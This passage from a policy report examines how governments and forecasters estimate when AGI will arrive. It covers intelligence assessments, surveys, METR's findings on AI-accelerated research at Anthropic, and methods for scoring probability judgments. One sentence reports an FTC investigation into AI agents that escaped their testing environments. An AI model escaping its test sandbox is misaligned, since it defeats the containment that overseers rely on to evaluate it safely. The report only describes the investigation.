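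The House report says that Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. It describes this mainly as a campaign to make other countries dependent on Chinese models, which fits Chan's view that Beijing wants adoption. But it also notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which a government would have little reason to do if it cared only about spreading them.

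Chan's argument has a gap, because a country doesn't need a government program to be in a race. American companies are trying to build AGI largely with private money, and Chinese companies could do the same while officials concentrate on factories. Most likely, several Chinese laboratories want AGI, and Beijing supports them for other reasons and has not ordered a crash program. Confidence that there is no crash program should be low, because the evidence is mostly public documents and a government might not announce one.

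### Another missile gap?

The missile gap is a poor comparison for Chinese AI capability. In 1960 many Americans believed the United States was falling behind when it was ahead, whereas almost everyone in the AI debate agrees that it leads and disagrees about how many months. Errors about Chinese AI are also smaller and quicker to correct. Intelligence agencies allowed for up to 500 Soviet missiles when the real number was four, while DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's differ by a factor of four. Settling the missile question took years and a new kind of satellite, but government testers checked Moonshot's claims about hacking within a week.

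The comparison works better for Chinese intentions. Americans may be mirror imaging if they infer that China is racing to AGI from the fact that American companies are, as analysts did when they expected the Soviets to want the missile force an American planner would want. Interests matter too, because the companies that would win contracts under the commission's proposal gain from fear of China, as the Air Force gained from high missile estimates.

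The Soviet atomic bomb is the better precedent for American expectations about chips. Analysts kept believing that the Soviets lacked uranium despite the calcium shipments, and after the 1949 test many Americans credited spies for the bomb. Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American developers, and some have copied American models. But an analyst who attributes every good Chinese model to copying or smuggling has no reason to ask whether China needs as many chips as American developers use.

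## What governments and forecasters say about when AGI will arrive

American intelligence agencies gave no date for AGI in the AI section of their March 2026 threat assessment. Most of the national security professionals who answered a 2026 survey expect AGI by 2032, while a panel of AI experts leans toward 2050. The two groups are partly predicting different things. They also lack some of the best evidence on how fast AI is improving, because AI companies publish only part of what they know.

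### The 2026 threat assessment

The U.S. Intelligence Community devoted about a page of its annual assessment to AI. It called China the most capable competitor and wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". The agencies did not estimate how likely China is to reach this goal or explain what global leadership would consist of. A country could lead in its best models, in chips or in how widely people use AI. The only Chinese effort they described was a push to spread AI at home and abroad.

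The assessment mainly covers threats in the coming year, which might explain why the agencies left out AGI. But they looked further ahead on other subjects, projecting that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. On quantum computing, they identified the key milestone as a computer that can break current encryption. They noted that no country had built one, called the timeframe unclear and listed the obstacles. They could have written a similar paragraph about AGI without committing to a year. They may have a fuller judgment that is not public, since the National Intelligence Council offered policymakers more information in a classified setting.

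### What Congress has asked for

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defense act, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must analyze, over several time horizons, which technologies could lead to AGI, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it. It must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part.

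Because the committee's task covers both the technology and America's rivals, its report could come closer to a net assessment than an NIE would. But Congress did not define AGI in the section or require dates or probabilities. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition instead. Most of the named members run the armed services or manage Pentagon budgets and technology. The Pentagon's intelligence chief has a seat, but the CIA and the National Intelligence Council will take part only if the secretary invites them. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027, so nobody will have a duty to check its forecasts against events.

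*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), which a North Carolina congressman proposed in June 2026, would create a standing cell of Pentagon analysts to continuously track the progress of China and other adversaries toward AGI. The analysts would draw on secret reporting from the CIA and other agencies and write classified assessments at least once a year. The amendment defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts in a wide variety of fields, including weapons, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. It would also require the Pentagon to define tiers of AGI to guide what spies look for. The tiers are a good idea, since a rival's system that hacks as well as an expert would matter long before one that can do every job. But the same analysts would also recommend countermeasures and strategies for keeping the United States ahead, which would give them a reason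 to find a threat.

Senators Husted and Warner (2026) proposed the *China AI Power Report Act*, which would require an annual report on the performance and output of Chinese chips, the computing power that went into leading Chinese models, and whether those models could "substantially automate or accelerate" AI research. The report would have to compare Chinese models with the best American ones, but it would not have to estimate when AGI will arrive. Allen Dulles could not give Kennedy that kind of comparison in 1960 because his estimates covered only foreign forces.

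### Officials who have named a date

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, is one of the few senior officials to name a year. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2025 speech in which she recalled that Europe's budget planners had not expected AI to approach human reasoning until around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. Scientists publicly objected to the remark.

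Von der Leyen's forecast is nearly impossible to score because she did not specify what would count as approaching human reasoning. Negele and colleagues describe 2025 models that earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still got logical trick questions wrong. On that evidence, people could disagree about whether her forecast came true a year early or still hasn't come true. Negele and colleagues consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. They also found that European institutions had little ability to follow progress at the leading laboratories, which makes it doubtful that she based her remark on a careful estimate.

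The most detailed evidence on what American officials believe comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology. The think tank surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, 87 percent of whom had worked for the US government. Their median date for the arrival of AGI-like systems was 2032, and 80 percent expected them by 2035. Thirty-nine percent were confident that reliable warning signs would come first, and 39 percent were skeptical.

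These are personal opinions, and the sample probably leans toward early dates. The researchers invited 350 people through their professional networks and other participants, so people who already took AI seriously were more likely to take part. Of those with government experience, only about a fifth had served in an intelligence agency. Several participants rejected the question. One wrote that AGI was not a useful construct for policy, and others suspected companies of bending the definition to attract investment.

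Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the survey's dates are close to those of professional forecasters, and infer that different groups have recognized the same leap in capability. But the respondents may simply have read the forecasts. Of the two forecasts the researchers cite, one comes from a group known for early dates, and the other is for "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than AGI. Another panel of professional forecasters gave much later dates.

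### Dates from outside government

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80 percent likely, so quoting the dates without that condition makes the forecasts sound earlier than they are. The experts gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 if it comes this century, so their overall chance for 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. By the same arithmetic, it is about 20 percent for 2039 and 60 percent for 2065. Their overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s.

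The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an earlier milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The authors' favorite method starts from the current "uplift", which is 2 if AI makes programmers twice as fast, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, estimates that uplift is 2 in mid-2026, expects uplift minus one to double every five months, and thinks an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

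The starting point is uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them four times as fast, but they may be overstating the benefit of their own product, while Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from an outside study, as roughly the lower bound. Starting from 1.04 would take about 8.9 doublings and move the date to early 2030, a delay of only about two years, provided that the growth rate holds. A third author gives a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035, after lowering the model's figures because they seemed too confident. All of these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing them down.

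METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the trend that many of these forecasters watch most closely, the growth in models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months in METR's original data, and that the update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. Doubling used to take longer. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

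If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow from 24 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, in about 26 months. The growth rate seems solid. When the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about five months of progress at the same rate.

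It is much less clear what a horizon of 2,000 hours would mean. The trend rests largely on tasks whose results a computer can check, and models are weaker where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. *Q2.5* gives time horizons less weight than earlier work by the same team, which relied on them alone, because nobody knows which horizon would amount to replacing a programmer.

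### How the definition moves the date

The forecasts refer to quite different events:

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one author | leading AI company could do without human programmers | 60% by January 2030 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | median 2032 |
| Negele and colleagues | AI matches people at most economically useful cognitive work | plausible 2030–2040, or earlier |
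| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | affordable AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | the same | median 2050, if before 2100 |

The institute's definition is the strictest. In every mainly non-physical occupation, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Even then, the forecast counts AGI as having arrived only when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists.

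The word "every" in the institute's definition probably delays the AGI date the most. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI overtakes professionals in 60 percent of occupations by 2031 and 95 percent by 2038, but doesn't master the last one until 2050. Someone who defines AGI as doing most jobs would date it to 2031 or earlier, and someone using the institute's definition would date it to 2050 or later, even if they agreed about what AI can do in each year. A government that planned around the second date would face most of the economic and military effects almost two decades early.

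Different definitions can't explain the whole spread. The security professionals' definition, human-level intelligence in all domains, is also demanding, though it doesn't require AI to beat top professionals or to be affordable. Yet their median is 18 years earlier than the experts'. Some of that gap must come from who answered, and some may come from people who skimmed the definition and answered using their own idea of AGI.

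Rephrasing the same definition can also shift researchers' answers by 10 to 15 years, according to RAND's study, most of which language models drafted before Sarma and colleagues checked and revised it. Between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Estimates that change this much in a year should probably be treated as rough impressions.

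### How earlier forecasts did

Nobody can yet check an AGI forecast, but some of the same forecasters have also predicted AI test scores. In an earlier exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants predicted the best scores models would reach by June 2025 on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Experts gave the actual results probabilities of only 21, 25 and 44 percent, and the superforecasters underestimated progress even more. In another study, most biosecurity experts expected AI to cross a critical threshold in 2030 or later, but it had already done so in early 2025.

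No single miss shows that the forecasts were poor, because events given a 25 percent chance should happen a quarter of the time. Three misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, although a single surge in AI progress would have raised all the scores together. The panel's more recent record is similar. In spring 2026 its experts predicted how long a task AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey opened. Less than three weeks later METR measured 3.1 hours, which meant that AI had already made about 85 percent of the increase the experts had expected to take eight months.

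The panel's AGI dates may also be too late, but its underestimates of benchmark progress are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Test scores have repeatedly risen faster than the usefulness of models at open-ended work, so a forecaster can underestimate the next benchmark and still be right that the last occupations will take decades to automate.

The AI Futures Project made more detailed predictions in *AI 2027* and has been grading them. By mid-2026 it judged that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the speed it had predicted. It says its biggest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI, at least as one survey measured it. The scenario also had the Chinese Communist Party consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the project now says does not seem to have happened. Its forecast of the technology was fairly close, but it misjudged a government's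 intentions, as American scientists did with Germany in 1942.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that the group's researchers moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and that two of them then moved theirs earlier in 2026. Every forecaster in that collection who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They were probably reacting to the same new models, so officials should not count each change as separate confirmation. Officials can also learn little about how stable a forecast is from a single month's version.

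### Evidence that companies hold

The date of AGI may depend most on how much AI is speeding up its own development, and the evidence on that is inside the AI companies. If progress doubles in speed, improvements that would have taken ten years will take five, and forecasters who extrapolate the old trend will predict a date that is years too late.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had unusually close access for an outside group. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR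 accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment.

The estimate comes mostly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration but called this substantially uncertain.

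METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic removed material, and it reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, especially if Chinese laboratories are among the readers. But outsiders can't test METR's conclusion, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

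*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an earlier document, Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The CIA's 2002 public paper on Iraq also left out doubts that were in the classified text. Those omissions made a danger look greater,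 whereas Anthropic's made the acceleration look smaller.

Readers drew different conclusions from METR's findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away, and that reality was now several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but thinks a runaway acceleration afterward is "far from inevitable". A doubling of speed shows that extra AI labor can help even when computing power is limited, but the shortage of computing power for experiments might still limit that help later.

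American companies hold the most informative data on whether AGI is near, but government analysts have no routine way to see it. National Intelligence Estimates cover foreign developments, and intelligence agencies don't normally study American companies. Many respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology survey also complained that the government could not test AI systems independently and had to rely on vendors' claims. Sarma and colleagues think companies are best placed to track how much of AI research is automated, but that each will hesitate to share its figures while competitors keep theirs private. They suggest that the government could arrange for companies to share the figures together.

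### The intelligence director's second job

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is now in a position to ask the companies for that evidence. In October 2026 President Trump named him one of four leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and other groups. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that the force has no budget or statutory authority and answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

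The access could improve an AGI estimate, but Clayton both authorizes NIEs and helps lead AI policy, which could distort the evidence. A company that gave Clayton figures for an estimate would know that Clayton also helps manage the government's relations with it, and might choose the figures accordingly. The Pentagon's report on AGI would not be fully separate from the Force either, because Emil Michael, another of the Force's leaders, is the Pentagon's research chief, and section 1535 gives the research chief a seat on the steering committee.

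A third leader, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. The investigators may obtain evidence that companies would not volunteer. But companies may give fewer outside evaluators access if they expect the evaluators' findings to reach a regulator. METR, one such evaluator, produced the most detailed outside account of how fast AI is speeding up its own development.

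Trump's executive order of September 29 also makes the question harder to define, because it tells agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Forecasters normally use the term for something much more advanced. In the Institute for Security and Technology survey, it meant AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains. If an official asked when China would have super intelligence, analysts following the order could correctly answer that it already does.

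## Tests of probability words, confidence levels and forecast scoring

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent what odds they had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 percent, another about 80 percent, and the rest something in between.

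Kent's remedy was a short list of terms with numbers attached. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take 6, and "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take 12. He reserved "possible" for events whose odds analysts could not estimate. He also wanted to ban phrases such as "remotely possible", which the CIA had used in 1948 to describe the chance of a Soviet bomb by mid-1950. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", replied that the list gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent conceded the second point. He never got the agencies to adopt the list, although a CIA survey described in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement only on "probable" and some of its equivalents.

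Vague probability words have affected decisions. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took that to mean the odds were favorable.

### The official terms

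American analysts now have an official list. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, tells them to choose from one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
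| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Some of the ranges are wide. An analyst who gives AGI a 22 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and one who gives it a 44 percent chance would both write "unlikely".

The directive also forbids analysts to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fair coin. Most people would say with high confidence that it has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. For a bent coin that nobody had ever tossed, 50 percent might still be the best estimate, but confidence would be low. Ten heads in a row would barely change the estimate for the fair coin but would greatly change the one for the bent coin.

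An agency might judge that there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has secretly trained a model better than any American one. It can state this with high confidence if it has good sources in every major laboratory. If it has only read the companies' press releases, its confidence should be low, and the president has a stronger reason to pay for better collection before acting on the figure.

Analysts often give a probability or a confidence level but not both. A 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American election included the official list of probability terms, but Friedman and colleagues found none of them in its key judgments. Two agencies had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump and a third had "moderate confidence", so readers had to guess how likely each agency thought it was. Wheaton, in *Looking at the Fine Print*, makes a similar complaint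 about an Iran estimate. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, the 2002 Iraq estimate was one of several that used confidence levels without explaining them.

### What readers understand

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether readers interpret the official terms as the directive intends. In an online study, 924 people saw the terms in one of four formats: with the range in brackets after each term, with a link to the full table, with the range in a pop-up, or with no numbers. Readers' own ranges overlapped the official ones by about two thirds on average with brackets, compared with about one third without numbers. The link and the pop-up helped much less than the brackets.

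A second experiment, with 1,202 online participants, used NATO's list of terms. According to *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, readers' interpretations matched the standard significantly more closely when they saw the numerical ranges, with or without the words, than when they saw only the words. The participants in these experiments were not officials, who may know the terms better. But Kent's opponents seem to have been right that readers will not absorb a glossary, and printing the numbers in the sentence is an easy fix.

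### How to score a forecast

To find out whether forecasts are any good, researchers usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better. In the following invented example, three analysts forecast four events in January, and an official scores them at the end of June:

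| Event | Happened? | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company releases the best open-weight model | yes | 80% (0.04) | 50% (0.25) | 100% (0) |
| Beijing announces a national AGI program | no | 10% (0.01) | 50% (0.25) | 0% (0) |
| Huawei meets its chip target | no | 30% (0.09) | 50% (0.25) | 0% (0) |
| AI time horizons double | yes | 60% (0.16) | 50% (0.25) | 0% (1.00) |
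| **Average score** | | **0.075** | **0.25** | **0.25** |

Analyst C was right three times out of four but scored no better than Analyst B, who always said 50 percent, because a confident mistake worsens a forecaster's score so much.

Analysts also can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If an analyst believes an event is 70 percent likely and says so, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 50 percent would worsen it to 0.25, and saying 100 percent would worsen it to 0.30. In general, someone who believes the probability is p but states q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

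A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 20 percent chance still gets a Brier score of 0.64 if it happens, so judging skill requires many forecasts.

### Canadian analysts and a forecasting tournament

The best public evidence on the accuracy of working intelligence analysts comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by fifteen government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, which let two outside experts compare the forecasts with what happened.

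The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Giving the events' overall frequency as every forecast would have scored 0.240. The analysts' main fault was excessive caution. Mandel and Barnes found that readers would have done better to treat a 75 percent forecast as 90 percent. The analysts were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, perhaps because they had to defend their judgments to skeptical managers.

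These results leave out many forecasts that were too vague to score. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, and Mandel and Barnes calculated that including them with partial credit would have raised the average score to 0.090. Other forecasts had no numbers and used words such as "could" and "might". Counting these as 50 percent forecasts would have raised the score to 0.097. That is still good, but an agency could protect its score by writing "could" whenever it was unsure, as American agencies did in much of their 1999 missile estimate.

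The largest body of evidence comes from a tournament that began in 2011. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, asked teams of researchers to forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and combined their forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records and then moving the result closer to 0 or 100 percent.

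*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports on two years of the tournament, with 743 participants and 199 events. Some people were consistently better forecasters than others, and they tended to have higher cognitive ability, know more about politics and be more open-minded. Training and teamwork also helped. The project randomly assigned some participants to teams and to an hour of training in subjects such as base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past. In the data that Friedman and colleagues analyzed, untrained people working alone averaged a Brier score of 0.189, compared with 0.136 for trained teams. The top 2 percent each year, whom the project called superforecasters, averaged 0.093. The results that earned them the label could have been partly luck, but they generally stayed ahead in later years.

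An hour of training takes few resources, and scoring forecasts takes little more. Yet Mandel and Barnes note that intelligence organizations seldom score forecasts, partly because analysts rarely use numbers and partly because nobody records the outcomes. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the profession's standards mostly come from prominent insiders whose ideas nobody had turned into testable hypotheses.

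### What words cost, and the fear of false precision

Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 of the project's forecasts, on 380 questions, to find out how much accuracy is lost when people use words instead of numbers. They rounded each forecast to the middle of the range that a word covers. "Likely", for example, became 67.5 percent. They then scored the forecasts again. Three confidence levels became three equal ranges, and phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true, became two. The average Brier scores got worse by these amounts:

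| Vocabulary | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven official terms | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| "We judge" and similar | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous because their scores were already tiny. If a superforecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. With only three ranges available, the forecast becomes 16.7 percent and the score 0.028, about 70 times as large but still good.

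For most forecasters, then, using the official terms reduces accuracy by almost nothing. The large losses come from using confidence levels or "we judge" in place of a likelihood, as the 2017 Russia assessment did. But the calculation assumes that every reader takes each term to mean the middle of its range, and experiments show that many readers don't, so the real loss is probably larger.

The usual objection to numbers is that they suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The National Intelligence Council wrote in 2007 that they "would imply more rigor than we intend". The tournament data partly answer this objection as it applies to forecasters. Participants could choose any percentage, and three quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five, so few were claiming to know the difference between 62 and 63 percent. Most of the finer distinctions they did make improved their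 scores. The exception was at the extremes, where rounding slightly improved the typical score of ordinary forecasters, who were often overconfident.

The other version is that officials might trust a number too much. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this with national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the weaker estimators, which is a reason to train analysts before asking them for percentages. The Defense Intelligence Agency has tried percentages before, putting them in two of its main products in 1976, according to a CIA article.

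### Easy questions and short horizons

*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study of 3,622 forecasts, found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the Canadian analysts' skill. Easy topics were a concern because the analysts chose what to forecast, and an analyst who often predicts that two countries will not go to war in the next six months will usually be right. The analysts were as accurate in their key judgments as in their other judgments. In the tournament, IARPA chose the questions, and Friedman and colleagues got similar results after separating out near-certain forecasts made in the last two weeks before a question closed.

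The objection about short horizons is much harder to answer. Tournament participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the Canadian forecasts covered about a year at most. Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show how precision affects forecasts many years ahead. An agency that scores well on next year's events has shown that it can express uncertainty honestly, which would help with an AGI estimate, but nobody has shown that the same skill extends to events twenty years away.

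### Scoring a forecast for 2045

Officials can't score a probability for AGI by 2045 until 2045, long after most decisions based on it, and even then they will have only one outcome to score it against. They may never be able to score an estimate that is conditional on a government's decision, such as the 2010–2015 window for Iran's bomb-grade uranium.

Asking for probabilities at earlier dates may do little to show which analyst to trust. In a hypothetical example, one analyst gives AGI a 2 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 40 percent chance by 2045, while another gives it 10 and 80 percent. If there is no AGI by the end of 2028, both will have excellent scores for that date. An official who had trusted them equally should then favor the first by only 52 to 48, because both had expected this outcome.

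A better early test is an event on which the two analysts disagree sharply and whose outcome will be known within about a year. One example is whether AI time horizons, the length of task that models can complete, will keep doubling at least every six months until the end of 2027. Suppose the first analyst gives this a 30 percent chance and the second 80 percent. If it happens, the official should give the second analyst's forecasts 73 percent of the weight and the first's 27 percent. The weighted average then puts the chance of AGI by 2045 at 69 percent, up from 60. If it doesn't happen, the chance falls to 49 percent.

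This only works if the analysts' short-range forecasts follow from their views about AGI. A third analyst might expect time horizons to grow quickly and still doubt that this will lead to AGI, in which case that growth would be weak evidence about the analyst's date. A good short-range record also doesn't prove that a forecaster is right about how short-range trends connect to AGI. ODNI tells analysts to identify indicators that would change their judgments, but it doesn't ask them to put probabilities on the indicators. Without those probabilities, nobody can score the indicators or work out how far they should shift the estimate.

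### AI systems as forecasters

A government could also put such questions to AI systems, which now forecast short-range events about as well as professionals. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament in early 2026 with 173 AI forecasting bots. On 99 of the questions, it compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals whose forecasts the bots couldn't see. The bots trailed by 1.25 points per question on a scale where zero means equal accuracy, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, they trailed by 20 points.

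Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the gap had narrowed to 0.26 points, far too small to show that the professionals were better. That doesn't prove the two are equal, and professionals still took the top four places in Metaculus's individual rankings. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored about 12 points worse than the professionals.

Other comparisons point the same way. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in August. Bots finished first and second when the contest ended in September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable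 from superforecasters on its benchmark. But the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. *The copier line* reports that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark had demonstrably beaten the market prices they were shown. On questions shown with a market price, a system might match the superforecasters largely by staying close to that price.

Like human forecasters, the bots in these contests have mostly been tested on questions that close within months. For an AGI estimate, an agency could have them answer hundreds of linked questions every month and score the answers, which would take analysts far too long. However, many of the bots run on models from the companies whose progress they would be forecasting, and a model might be biased about its own developer. An agency could check for this by scoring each model separately on questions about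 the company that built it.

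## Tests of red teams, rival teams and structured techniques

Scoring shows which analysts to trust, but only after the events they forecast. An agency that must deliver an estimate next month needs some way to find the mistakes in it now. Intelligence agencies have mainly tried four:

| Practice | Who does it, and when | Error it can catch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | a person or small office with orders to argue against a judgment, usually once a draft exists | an assumption that everyone shares | readers discount objections that come with the job |
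| Red team | a separate group that attacks a draft or plan, or reasons as the adversary would, at any stage | failure to imagine what a rival could do | nobody has to act on the findings |
| Competitive analysis | two or more teams that answer the same question from the same evidence | a conclusion that depends on who reached it | whoever picks the teams can pick the answer |
| Structured techniques | the analysts themselves, while they form a judgment | neglect of rival explanations | analysts skip steps, or fill in the form to suit what they already believe |

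Agencies use these names loosely. For example, the American intelligence reform law of 2004 uses "red team analysis" as another name for alternative analysis in general.

### Israel's devil's advocates

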